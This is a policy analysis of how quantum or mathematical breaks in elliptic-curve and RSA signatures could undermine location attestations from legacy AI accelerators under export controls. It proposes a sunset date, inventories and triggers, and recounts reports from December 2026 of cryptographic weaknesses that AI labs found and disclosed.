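Old chips' share of all computing also depends on how fast the total grows from 20 million H100-equivalents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that the total would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million by the end of 2027. Growth at that rate from the 2025 figure would lead to the same total. The stock tripled in 2025, but it could not keep tripling every year for another decade, because it would grow almost 60,000-fold and require far more electricity than the world generates. The table uses two slower rates, 50% a year and doubling every year. It gives figures for the end of 2031 and the end of 2035, both deadline years in government rules for replacing older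 cryptography.

| Year and rate of loss | Chips still running | H100-equivalents | Share if total grows 50% a year | Share if total doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031, λ = 0.1 | 4.7 million | 6.1 million | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 2031, λ = 0.3 | 1.4 million | 1.8 million | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 2035, λ = 0.1 | 3.1 million | 4.1 million | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 2035, λ = 0.3 | 420,000 | 550,000 | 0.05% | 0.003% |

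These chips made up about 55% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. Their share falls sharply in every row, mostly because new chips increase the total. If the total doubled every year and no old chip ever stopped working, the share would still be below 1% by the end of 2031.

The number of chips could easily be higher than in the table. If Nvidia kept selling a million chips with elliptic-curve keys every quarter until the end of 2027, that would add about 8.7 million chips, slightly more than doubling the starting number. The newer chips would also have had less time to fail.

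The curve's constant rate of loss is a simplification. A company that refits a building removes thousands of chips in one month, and parts wear out, so the real rate may rise with age. If it does, the 2035 figures for the low rate are too high, though the 2031 figures would be less affected.

### Whether waiting solves the problem

Even if legacy accelerators soon provide less than 1% of the world's computing, a regulator may not be able to wait for them to stop mattering, because the danger probably doesn't depend on their share of the total. A rule that limits how much computing anyone may use for training is more likely to state a fixed amount, which old chips can supply however many new ones exist elsewhere. At the high rate of loss, the 1.8 million H100-equivalents left in 2031 would be more than 100 times as many as in the cluster that trained Llama 3. Even the 420,000 chips left in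 2035 are nearly as many as Epoch thinks smugglers took to China in two years.

Old chips can also matter more in some countries than their global share suggests. The smuggled chips were 3% of the world's stock but a third of China's. A country that cannot buy new accelerators has a strong reason to keep its old ones, and its total computing power grows more slowly, so legacy chips could remain a substantial part of that total long after they have become negligible in the United States.

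Age does reduce the danger in other ways. Training a large model takes many closely connected chips, and a buyer who collects a few hundred at a time from different sellers may struggle to assemble a working cluster. Old chips also use more power than new ones for the same work. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need around 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But these difficulties apply mainly to large-scale training, because someone who wants to run existing models can divide the work among many small sites.

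Resale is a bigger problem for a strategy of waiting, because it breaks the connection between retirement and loss. The high rate in the table came from an economic life, the time after which the first owner no longer finds the chip worth having. If that owner sells it, the chip leaves the owner's records but stays in use. Let f be the annual rate of permanent failure, e the rate at which owners retire working chips, and r the fraction of those chips that find another user. The rate at which chips really leave service is

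λ = f + (1 − r)e.

With f = 0.05, e = 0.25 and no resale, λ is 0.3. If four in five retired chips go to new users, λ drops to 0.1, and the number still running at the end of 2031 rises from 1.4 million to 4.7 million. Nobody has published a good estimate of r, so a regulator that sees cloud companies retiring old chips cannot tell which row of the table applies.

The regulator may also not want the second owner to have the chip. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips could sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Those prices were for current or nearly current chips, and a ten-year-old H100 may not attract such a premium. But buyers barred from getting new chips will tend to value old ones more than buyers who can choose, especially where electricity is cheap.

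The number of legacy chips outside the United States could therefore hold steady while the world total falls. Suppose that 28% of the 8.5 million chips, or 2.4 million, were abroad at the end of 2025, the same share as for computing power overall. At the low rate of loss, 1.3 million of them would still be running at the end of 2031, along with 3.4 million in the United States. If American owners had sold a quarter of theirs abroad by then, the foreign total would be about 2.1 million, almost as many as at the start. Many would have passed from a few large cloud companies to buyers whose names an export regulator had never recorded.

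## Setting a date after which attestations are disregarded

A regulator that cannot wait for legacy chips to leave service can choose a sunset date, after which it disregards their attestations. Owners could still run the chips but would have to account for them in some other way. Governments have already set dates for retiring RSA and elliptic-curve signatures in their own computer systems, and a chip regulator could adopt those dates and the legal terms that go with them.

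### Deadlines for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (NIST IR 8547; Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 27 October 2026) sets out NIST's final plan for replacing the cryptographic algorithms that a quantum computer could break. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), NIST will deprecate these algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. The five years in between give lower-risk systems and older technology more time to change. They may need it, since NIST estimates that adoption across deployed technology could take 10 to 20 years.

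In NIST's draft of November 2024, keys with 112 bits of security, such as 2,048-bit RSA, had a deprecated stage, but keys with 128 bits or more went straight from acceptable to disallowed at the end of 2035, according to a copy of the signature table circulated by NAESB, a standards body for the energy industry. When Moody (2024) announced the draft on a mailing list, in *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, Mike Gardiner replied that it seemed odd to use something as if it were acceptable a few months before it became disallowed. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the final version deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve keys of every approved size after 2030, including P-384 and 4,096-bit RSA, the kinds of key in the published chip designs.

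Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed on 22 June 2026, sets earlier deadlines for the federal systems whose compromise would do the most damage. Agencies must move these "high value assets" and "high impact systems" to post-quantum methods for agreeing on encryption keys by 31 December 2030, and for digital signatures by 31 December 2031. These deadlines are four to five years before the previous target of 2035, as The Hacker News (2026) noted. Encryption has the earlier deadline because an adversary can record encrypted data today and decrypt it when a quantum computer arrives. A forger has no similar reason to start early, because a verifier who checked a signature before quantum computers could forge it was right to accept it.

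National security systems, such as those that handle classified information, follow a separate schedule set by the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA published its list of approved algorithms, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), in September 2022. New equipment for these systems generally has to comply with it from 1 January 2027.

| Rule | What it covers | Dates for signatures |
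|---|---|---|
| CNSA 2.0 | US national security systems | New purchases from 2027; only post-quantum signatures on software and firmware by 2030; older equipment updated or replaced by 2033 |
| Executive Order 14412 | High-value and high-impact federal systems outside national security | 31 December 2031 |
| NIST IR 8547 | Federal use of NIST's standards | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |

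Other governments have chosen different years. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) lists milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems in Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK. Parties to an AI treaty would therefore have to agree on a common date, or the same chip's attestation could be accepted in one country and disregarded in another.

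None of these dates applies to a cloud company's accelerators in Singapore. They would still put pressure on the Commerce Department as an export regulator, because it would run the Chip Security Act and NIST is part of it. After 2035, Commerce would be accepting from foreign chip owners the kinds of signatures that NIST no longer allowed federal agencies to make.

### From NIST's terms to a chip's status

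NIST describes the stages of a retirement in four terms, and each has a reasonable equivalent for attestations.

| NIST's term | What it means for a signature scheme | What it could mean for a legacy accelerator's attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Users may sign with it, and NIST knows of no security problem | It counts as evidence on its own |
| Deprecated | Users may still sign with it but accept some risk | It counts only alongside evidence that does not depend on the chip's key |
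| Disallowed | Users may no longer sign with it | A new attestation counts for nothing |
| Legacy use | Users may only check signatures made earlier | An old attestation still counts as evidence about the day the regulator received it |

"Deprecated" needs the most adjustment. Coker quotes Dustin Moody, who heads NIST's post-quantum project, describing one possible status as allowed but "at the user's own risk". This works for a federal agency that signs its own documents, because the agency that takes the risk also bears the consequences. But a chip's owner makes the attestation and the regulator relies on it, so an owner who is smuggling chips would be happy to take the risk of a forgery. The regulator can protect itself by asking for a second kind of evidence, such as an audit report or an inspector's count, while attestations are deprecated.

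### How two earlier retirements went

Web browsers retired SHA-1 in this way. Certificate authorities once used this hash function to sign websites' certificates. An authority signs a certificate's hash instead of its full text, so anyone who can construct two certificates with the same hash can get the harmless one signed and attach the signature to the fraudulent one. In 2005 the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues showed that finding such a collision would take much less work than it should. NIST told federal agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 after 2010, then extended the deadline by three years.

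In November 2013 Microsoft announced that certificate authorities were to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates by 1 January 2016, and that Windows would reject existing ones from 1 January 2017. Mozilla made Firefox reject newly issued SHA-1 certificates at the start of 2016, but reversed the change within days because it had cut off people whose security software generated its own SHA-1 certificates. Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public authorities in late January 2017, four weeks before researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first actual SHA-1 collision on 23 February. Microsoft's browsers followed on 9 May, four months after Microsoft's own deadline and eleven weeks after the collision was published.

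The best-known exemptions went to payment companies. In February 2016 Mozilla let the certificate authority Symantec issue nine new SHA-1 certificates for Worldpay, which had more than 10,000 payment terminals that could not accept anything newer. Two other processors, TSYS and First Data, obtained exceptions later that year, after cryptographers checked the proposed certificates for signs of a collision attack. Google also let companies keep using SHA-1 certificates from their own private authorities in Chrome until early 2019. The federal government has taken even longer to retire SHA-1. NIST's *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (2024) still proposed a schedule for its final removal, 19 years after Wang's result.

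Intel's closure of an attestation service is closer to the case of AI chips. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is a feature of some Intel processors that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and lets the processor attest to what is running. The original version used a signature scheme called EPID, and verifiers had to send each attestation to Intel's server for checking. Intel shut down the entire service on 2 April 2025. It said that many products that relied on the service were no longer supported, and that newer ones used only the replacement.

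Before the date, users had to move either to Intel Trust Authority, a commercial service that checks attestations on a customer's behalf, or to a set of tools that customers can run themselves to check attestations signed with ECDSA. Intel restricted access to the test version of the old service from 29 September 2024 and kept to the closing date it had announced. *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*, a notice posted on Intel's forum by Scott_R_Intel, did postpone a related date, moving the end of two old interfaces from 31 October 2025 to 30 April 2026.

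The closure affected owners differently depending on their processor. According to Intel, all consumer processors with SGX and the Xeon E series supported EPID, but the third generation of Xeon Scalable server chips dropped it. Owners whose processors supported both attestation schemes had to change software, while those whose processors supported only EPID had to replace the machine or do without remote attestation. Closing the server ruled out exemptions because nobody else could check a new EPID attestation. A chip regulator that ran the only official verifier could enforce a cutoff date just as completely.

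Neither case required anyone to solve the problem that legacy accelerators present. Websites could get new certificates within minutes, and most SGX customers could switch to ECDSA attestation, which their newer processors already supported. ECDSA is now the only type of SGX attestation Intel supports, and a quantum computer would break it too.

### Chrome's 102 days

A much faster retirement began on 3 December 2026, when Google published *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). It announced that from 15 March 2027, 102 days later, Chrome will no longer trust certificate authorities that use keys on the P-256 elliptic curve. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) found that about one in four unexpired web certificates comes from such an authority. Nearly all of these certificates will expire before the deadline anyway. Chrome can act quickly because web certificates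 are short-lived, unlike those for AMD's server processors.

Chrome's rule doesn't cover legacy accelerators with P-384 keys, but its distinction between keys is useful. Chrome will reject a P-256 key anywhere in the chain above a website but, for now, accept one belonging to the website itself. Garrett explains in *What do we do with keys?* (2026) that breaking an authority's key endangers every site rather than just one. A manufacturer's certifying keys and its chips' device keys differ in the same way.

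A chip regulator could set one date for certificates and a later one for device keys. Manufacturers can reissue the certificates with post-quantum signatures, so the regulator could refuse the old ones within a year or two. The device keys may be impossible to replace, so the regulator could accept them for longer. Between the two dates, a forger would have to attack chips one by one.

### A sunset clause for chips

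An export rule or treaty could include a clause like this. The dates assume that Congress passes the Chip Security Act in December 2026 and that the requirement to check chips' locations begins about a year later.

1. The clause applies to every accelerator model on an attached list, and to any later model that the manufacturer sells without a post-quantum device key.
2. From 1 January 2029, the regulator accepts an attestation from a listed chip only if the chip's certificates carry post-quantum signatures and the owner supplies supporting evidence that does not depend on the chip's key.
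3. By the same day, owners submit an inventory of their listed chips, with a fresh attestation from each, and the regulator checks a sample in person.
4. After 31 December 2031, the regulator gives new attestations from listed chips no weight.
5. An attestation that the regulator received earlier remains evidence about the day it arrived, unless the regulator finds that someone could already have forged it.
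6. The regulator may give an owner up to twelve more months to arrange other evidence, but may not extend the period in which attestations count.
7. A listed chip that no other accepted evidence covers after the sunset date enters the unverified tier.
8. The regulator may bring these dates forward but may not postpone them.

A list of models is easier to apply than a description of cryptographic features, because licences and shipping records already name the model. The second half of the first provision is meant to stop the list from growing. Continued sales of chips with elliptic-curve keys could double the number of chips the regulator eventually has to deal with. When the web phased out SHA-1, certificate authorities similarly stopped issuing certificates that used it a year before browsers stopped accepting them. An export regulator could go further and refuse licences for new chips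 without post-quantum keys.

A chip could leave the list if its manufacturer found a safe way to give it a post-quantum key. Suppose the chip generates the new key itself and registers it by signing a message with its old key. Once the old signature scheme is broken, a forger can sign such a message too and register a key of their own. The forger's attestations would then have valid post-quantum signatures and would still be accepted after the cutoff date. Registration over a network therefore has to finish while the old signatures are still secure. After that, a technician would have to register the new key in person, with access to the chip.

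The warning period in the draft is about five years overall, and attestations keep their full weight for the first two. Owners can use the time to arrange audits, or to schedule the chips' replacement for when they would have bought new ones anyway, though they cannot replace a key in the fuses. An H100 bought in 2025 and depreciated over six years will have a book value of zero in 2031.

Once someone can forge a chip's signature, they can also forge an attestation dated 2028. To rely on an earlier attestation from that year, the regulator therefore has to prove that it already had the record in 2028. It can do so with hashes, which Shor's algorithm does not break. It hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single value remains. It publishes that value or gives it to the other parties to a treaty. Any later change to a record would produce a different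 final value. To prove that one attestation was among 10,000, the regulator needs to show only that attestation and 14 other hashes.

Exemptions are more dangerous for chips than they were for payment terminals. Worldpay had no wish to forge a certificate, and the experts who examined its request were looking for an attack by someone else. A chip owner who asks for more time may be the one who would gain from a forgery. The draft therefore lets a regulator extend the deadline for producing other evidence, but not the period during which attestations count. For instance, a hospital with 64 old GPUs could have an extra year to arrange an inspection, but the regulator would disregard its attestations in the meantime.

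The unverified tier is a legal category for chips whose attestations the regulator does not accept and which it counts by other means. Placing a chip in this tier need not make it illegal to own or invalidate a licence. Under the Chip Security Act, the owner could fall back on periodic audits. But the chip's legal status has to change automatically at the sunset. Otherwise the regulator would have to bring a separate case over every chip the next day, and an owner who did nothing would be no worse off than one who prepared.

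### The inventory taken before the date

Before attestations lose their value, a regulator can use them to help match each chip's digital identity to a physical object. An inspector who finds an H100 in 2033 cannot rely on its attestation. But if the regulator has a trustworthy record from 2028 of that chip's serial number, position and physical features, the inspector can compare the object with the record.

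The regulator would first send a nonce to every listed chip on the same day. While signatures are sound, an operator could not make one chip answer for two. The owner would list the board serial number and server for each chip identity, and the regulator would compare the identities with the manufacturer's shipping records. Any chip that was shipped to the owner but did not answer would need an explanation, such as a sale or a certificate of destruction.

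Inspectors would next visit the site at short notice and choose chips at random. For each one, they would find the board, disconnect its server from the network so that no other machine could answer, and ask for a fresh attestation through their own equipment. A match would connect the serial number on the board with the key inside the chip. They would not have to examine everything. If 1% of the chips on a list were missing, the chance that a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them is

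1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If 40% were missing, a sample of six would give about the same chance. Finally, the regulator would sign the completed inventory with a post-quantum key and store it with the recorded attestations.

The inventory gets out of date as chips are sold, moved and scrapped, so owners would have to report changes and the regulator would have to repeat its visits. It also leaves out any chip its owner never declared. But if an undeclared chip later replaced a declared one, inspectors would notice unless it had the right serial number and physical features.

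There is good evidence that owners would find even the paperwork difficult. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how 24 of them were preparing to replace vulnerable cryptography. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that none had fully carried out all three practices GAO checked: keeping an inventory of vulnerable systems, identifying the money needed to change them, and testing the new algorithms. Only one agency had fully carried out any of them, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026). Most inventories did not include all of the agency's high-value and high-impact systems.

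These agencies had been under instructions since 2022 and had no obvious reason to hide anything. GAO blamed a lack of cryptographic expertise and of established procedures. Scale was also a problem. One department's unclassified systems supported more than 4 million devices, about half the number of chips with elliptic-curve keys that Nvidia had sold by late 2025. GAO made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies, and only 12 agencies agreed with them outright.

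The comparison probably makes chip owners look worse than they would be. An agency has to search its software for every use of RSA, whereas an accelerator is expensive, was bought on an invoice, and can return an identifier when queried. The large cloud companies know where their GPUs are. The audit also covered February 2024 to September 2025, before Executive Order 14412 set firm deadlines, so it is not evidence of how agencies respond to firm deadlines. But some chip owners have reasons to conceal their chips, and many second owners will be small companies with no compliance staff. A regulator should expect a substantial number of inventories to be incomplete when they are due. Under the draft clause, chips missing from the inventories would enter the unverified tier after the sunset unless their owners produced other evidence.

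The regulator can take the inventory before anyone agrees on a sunset date. If someone has secretly learned to forge attestations by 2028, an inventory taken that year may list chips that were never there, a problem that one taken in 2027 might avoid. Taking it early costs little, and the physical records would be useful even if the signatures stayed secure for decades.

### Choosing the date

Setting the date too early discards evidence that is still useful. If Commerce chose the end of 2028, it would give up the chips' signed location replies about a year after first requiring them, and would have to send auditors to check locations that a server could have checked. Much of the burden would fall on honest owners, through staff time and perhaps lower resale prices, while a smuggler whose chips had never answered a nonce would be unaffected.

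A broken scheme can also remain useful for a while. Garrett argues this for the security chips in ordinary computers, many of which support only one elliptic curve, P-256. Physically extracting a key from one of these chips costs at most tens of thousands of dollars. As long as breaking P-256 costs more than that, a weak key in hardware is still safer than a strong one on a disk. Similarly, a smuggler who buys an H100 accelerator for $25,000 and sells it in China for up to twice as much gains at most $25,000, so spending $100,000 to compute its device key would lose money. This holds only if the manufacturer has secured the certificates above the device key. Even then, a government that wanted the chips for military work might pay.

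Setting the date too late creates false assurance. If all 10,000 replies from a licensed data centre pass every morning, the regulator sends its few inspectors elsewhere. That may be worse than having no replies, because without them the regulator would know it needed to inspect the data centre.

The two costs can be compared with a simple model. Let *a* be the cost of disregarding sound attestations for a year, and *c* the cost of trusting forgeable ones for a year. Suppose that nobody announces the break, so that the regulator stops relying on attestations only at the sunset date T. Moving T slightly later saves *a* if the break has not yet happened and costs *c* if it has. The best date is the one at which these balance:

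a × P(no break by T) = c × P(break by T),

which gives

P(break by T) = a ÷ (a + c).

If a year of false assurance is four times as harmful as a year without usable attestations, the regulator should stop accepting attestations when the chance that someone has broken the scheme reaches one in five. GAO cites experts who expect a quantum computer capable of breaking it within 10 to 20 years. If we take the middle of that range and assume an even chance of a break within 15 years of the end of 2026, with the same risk in each year, the chance reaches one in five in late 2031. If false assurance is nine times as harmful, the best date is in the spring of 2029, and if the two are equally harmful, it is 2041.

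The right date depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. Assuming a constant risk probably overstates the danger from quantum computers in the next two or three years, but a mathematical advance could come at any time. The NSA's warning of December 2026 is also a reason to assume more risk than GAO's experts did. The model still shows that a regulator who fears false assurance should not wait until a break is likely.

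Of the official dates, 31 December 2031 is a better choice for device keys than the end of 2035. By the 2031 date, the US government will have stopped relying on these signatures in its own most important systems, and it would be hard to justify trusting them for four more years when they come from people with a reason to forge them. The later date would affect fewer chips, perhaps a third to two-thirds as many. But the chips still running in 2031 would need other evidence only where the regulator had been relying on attestations, and a large share will probably be in the United States, outside the scope of the Chip Security Act.

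Owners will ask for more time as 2031 approaches, and the history of SHA-1 suggests that some of them will get it. The rule against postponement would help, although a legislature or the treaty parties could amend it. A regulator could keep to the date more easily than a browser maker could, because disregarding an attestation doesn't switch off anyone's chip. But relying on the date alone would be unsafe. If someone published a working attack in 2028, a regime with only the 2031 cutoff would keep accepting forgeries for three years.

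## Ending reliance when an attack becomes possible

A trigger is a defined event or finding that ends reliance on attestations. A regulator with a trigger could stop accepting attestations the same week someone published a working attack, or keep using them if nobody came close to one. But unlike a fixed end date, a trigger only works if somebody notices that it has occurred and is willing to declare it. Chip owners would also get little warning, so the regulator would need to have another way of accounting for the chips ready.

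### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A published estimate of the quantum computer needed falls below a set size | An attack takes less hardware than experts thought | No such machine may exist, and the best estimates may be secret |
| A laboratory demonstrates a set number of error-corrected qubits | Hardware is approaching the size needed | Developers may stop publishing, and a mathematical attack may need no quantum computer |
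| Someone publicly breaks a smaller key | The whole method works on a real machine | Full-size keys may fall soon afterwards |
| A government agency finds the scheme unsafe | People who can see secret evidence consider reliance dangerous | The agency may prefer to keep quiet |
| A verifier detects a forged attestation | Someone has an attack and is using it | Good forgeries look genuine, so most will pass |

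### How large a quantum computer would need to be

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. The standard estimates assume physical qubits that make an error about once in a thousand operations, which is far too often for Shor's algorithm. Designers therefore build each reliable logical qubit from hundreds of physical ones. The difficulty of an attack depends on how many qubits and operations it needs.

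In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a quantum computer with 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in eight hours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney 2025) cut the estimate to less than a million qubits without assuming any better hardware, though the time rose to just under a week. Most of the logical qubits are kept in dense storage, where each takes 430 physical qubits, while those in use take 1,352 each. One run lasts about 12 hours, and an attacker should expect to need nine or ten runs, or about five days.

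Breaking elliptic-curve keys takes a smaller quantum computer. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, March 2026) estimates that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could compute a 256-bit private key. The attack uses 70 to 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that use most of the computing resources. At 15 microseconds per gate, it would take 18 to 23 minutes. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites newer circuits with 25 to 28 million gates, which would take about seven minutes at the same speed.

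Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, withheld their circuits so that nobody could use them for an attack. Instead, they published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that the circuits exist and work without seeing them. Withholding the circuits gained little time, because an independent group openly published a construction with similar resource requirements in June, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026).

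Other designs need fewer qubits but assume better hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) would factor a 2,048-bit number in a month with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits, or in a day with 400,000. Each qubit would need connections to ten others, and Babbush and colleagues think a larger machine with four connections per qubit is probably easier to build. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, needed only 22,593 qubits, of a kind that resists one of the two main types of error. These would have to run for about 100 years between errors of that type, far longer than anyone has measured. Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, showed that a machine divided into linked modules could take only 16% longer than a single unit.

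| Key | Estimate | Physical qubits | Time per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048-bit RSA | Gidney, May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| 2,048-bit RSA | *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | A month |
| 2,048-bit RSA | Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.1 days |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
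| 256-bit elliptic curve | Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | About 29,600 | About an hour |

The published chip designs use keys longer than 256 bits. Babbush and colleagues put the number of logical qubits at about 4.5 times the key length, so a 384-bit key on P-384 would need about 1,700, compared with 1,200 for a 256-bit key. The number of gates in this attack grows roughly with the cube of the key length, so the work would be about 3.4 times as great. That suggests 60 to 80 minutes per key on perhaps 750,000 physical qubits. Based on Gidney's figures, breaking a 4,096-bit RSA key, the kind at the top of AMD's server certificate chains, would take about twice as many logical qubits as breaking a 2,048-bit key and six times the work. An attacker would need about a month, but would then have a key that certifies a whole product line.

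Estimates of how many qubits an attack needs are a poor trigger on their own for ending reliance. A trigger set at an estimate of a million qubits would have ended reliance in May 2025, when the largest machines had little more than a thousand. The estimates are better evidence for choosing a sunset date. Gidney didn't expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he supported NIST's draft deadlines of 2030 and 2035 because he thought security shouldn't depend on slow progress.

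### The machines so far

Nobody is known to have a quantum computer that can break the keys in use. *Quantum Horizon* (June 2026) reports that the largest machines have 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits. IBM's Condor has 1,121 and Atom Computing's array has 1,180. Quantinuum's Helios has demonstrated 48 logical qubits, and a system from Harvard, MIT and QuEra has demonstrated up to 96.

Breaking a 256-bit key would take about 400 times as many physical qubits as current machines have. It would take only about twelve times as many logical qubits, but that figure makes the machines look closer to an attack than they are, because the qubits must also last through tens of millions of operations. A trigger set at 100 logical qubits could be met next month without putting any chip at risk. A better trigger would also specify how many operations the machine must complete without an uncorrected error.

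Pappalardo and colleagues suggest a test that would measure both. The machine would solve a discrete logarithm problem, a relative of the elliptic-curve one, with a 512-bit prime. This takes 208 logical qubits and about 5 million Toffoli gates per run, compared with about 1,460 qubits and 58 million gates in their attack on a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. The test uses all the components of an attack on 2,048-bit RSA, so if it succeeded, the remaining problem would mostly be size. Ordinary computers can also solve this problem, so a regulator would need evidence that a quantum computer had done it.

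Babbush and colleagues doubt that attacks on small keys will give useful warning of attacks on larger ones. They expect progress to come in jumps as developers overcome particular engineering obstacles. A company that overcame all of them before attacking a 32-bit key might be able to attack a 256-bit key soon afterwards. They would see a public break of a 32-bit key as a possible sign that the world had switched to post-quantum cryptography too late.

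Progress on ordinary computers can also cause false alarms. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer used the company's AI model Claude to help factor a 270-digit number, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). Claude coordinated the computing, and the project used no new algorithm. A trigger set off by any impressive factoring result could have ended reliance on 1,200-digit keys, even though those keys were no weaker than before.

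### Whoever breaks the keys first may keep quiet

The main objection to triggers is that the first people able to forge attestations may tell nobody. A smuggler would lose the use of the method by revealing it, and an intelligence agency would lose much more. Babbush and colleagues expect quantum developers to publish less as they approach a working machine. If a regime relied on a public announcement, it might keep accepting forgeries until a second group made the same discovery and published it.

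Babbush and colleagues think that thefts of cryptocurrency might reveal early code-breaking quantum computers before anyone announces them. About 1.7 million bitcoins are held in an old format that leaves their public keys visible. At the price of about $51,000 in early December 2026, they were worth around $87 billion, so a thief with a quantum computer would be unlikely to attack GPUs first. Breaking Bitcoin's 256-bit keys would also take a smaller machine than breaking a chip's 384-bit keys. A regulator could treat a wave of unexplained withdrawals as a warning, but it might get no such warning if an intelligence agency had the machine, because the agency would have every reason not to steal the coins.

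Surprise inspections would give more direct evidence. If an inspector found an empty slot while something nearby was still answering challenges with the missing chip's key, someone would have copied or computed the key. The regulator might not know which, so one case would not prove that the signature scheme had failed. Several cases at sites with different owners would be much stronger evidence, particularly if the owners could not physically extract keys.

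### December 2026

In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI almost certainly had major unpublished results relevant to code-breaking. According to Newsroom America, this grew into a rumour that AI had made factoring large numbers much easier.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. One described a quantum attack on the standards, while the other three supported the security of lattice methods. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that cryptographers saw no practical threat. Many readers assumed the rumour had been about these papers.

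Two days later the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026) pointed out in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance did not say anyone had broken an algorithm. The NSA suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that operators could not yet upgrade. It would be unlikely to do so if it thought large RSA keys were about to fail.

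The NSA also addressed the problem that legacy accelerators present, warning that signatures on firmware and hardware roots of trust "may be difficult or impossible to update after acquisition" and telling operators to plan to replace hardware where necessary (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Eight technology companies supported the government's guidance the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed on something important. He advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

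On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in use, and was separate from Anthropic's lattice papers. He said the agency had learned of it through classified channels, but would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. The NCSC kept its timetable, with the highest-priority systems due to move by the end of 2030. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, asked organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

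The *Financial Times* reported the same day, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the findings did not break 2,048-bit RSA. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) adds that there was no public evidence that Bitcoin's elliptic-curve keys were in danger. Bitcoin's price still fell by about 15% in a day.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They moved the migration of their own systems forward several years, to the first half of 2027, and noted that American laboratories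 were not the only ones doing this research.

They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. Nobody has publicly stated which algorithms are affected, how much computing an attack would take or whether it needs a quantum computer. Google announced on 3 December that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities with P-256 keys, which may be a hint that elliptic curves are involved. It isn't proof, and a weakness in P-256 might not extend to P-384.

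### Which triggers would have worked

If the Chip Security Act's location checks had already been running in December 2026, a trigger based on qubits would have had no effect, because the largest quantum computers were no bigger than the week before. A threshold of 500,000 qubits may be much too high if the new mathematics reduces the number of qubits an attack needs, and any qubit threshold is irrelevant if an attack can run on ordinary computers.

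The other public triggers would also have failed, because nobody had published a lower estimate based on the discovery, broken a smaller key with it or shown a forged attestation. Only a government finding could have ended reliance, and only under a broadly worded rule, such as one covering any official warning of a new weakness in public-key cryptography in use. A rule that required the NSA to find P-384 unsafe would not have been met, because the NSA named no algorithm.

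The secrecy also made old attestations harder to judge, because an attestation is good evidence only if nobody could have forged it when it was made. If the weakness does affect chip signatures, a regulator would need to know when the companies found it and whether anyone else might have found it earlier. Commerce might be able to learn the companies' dates in confidence, but a foreign treaty partner probably could not.

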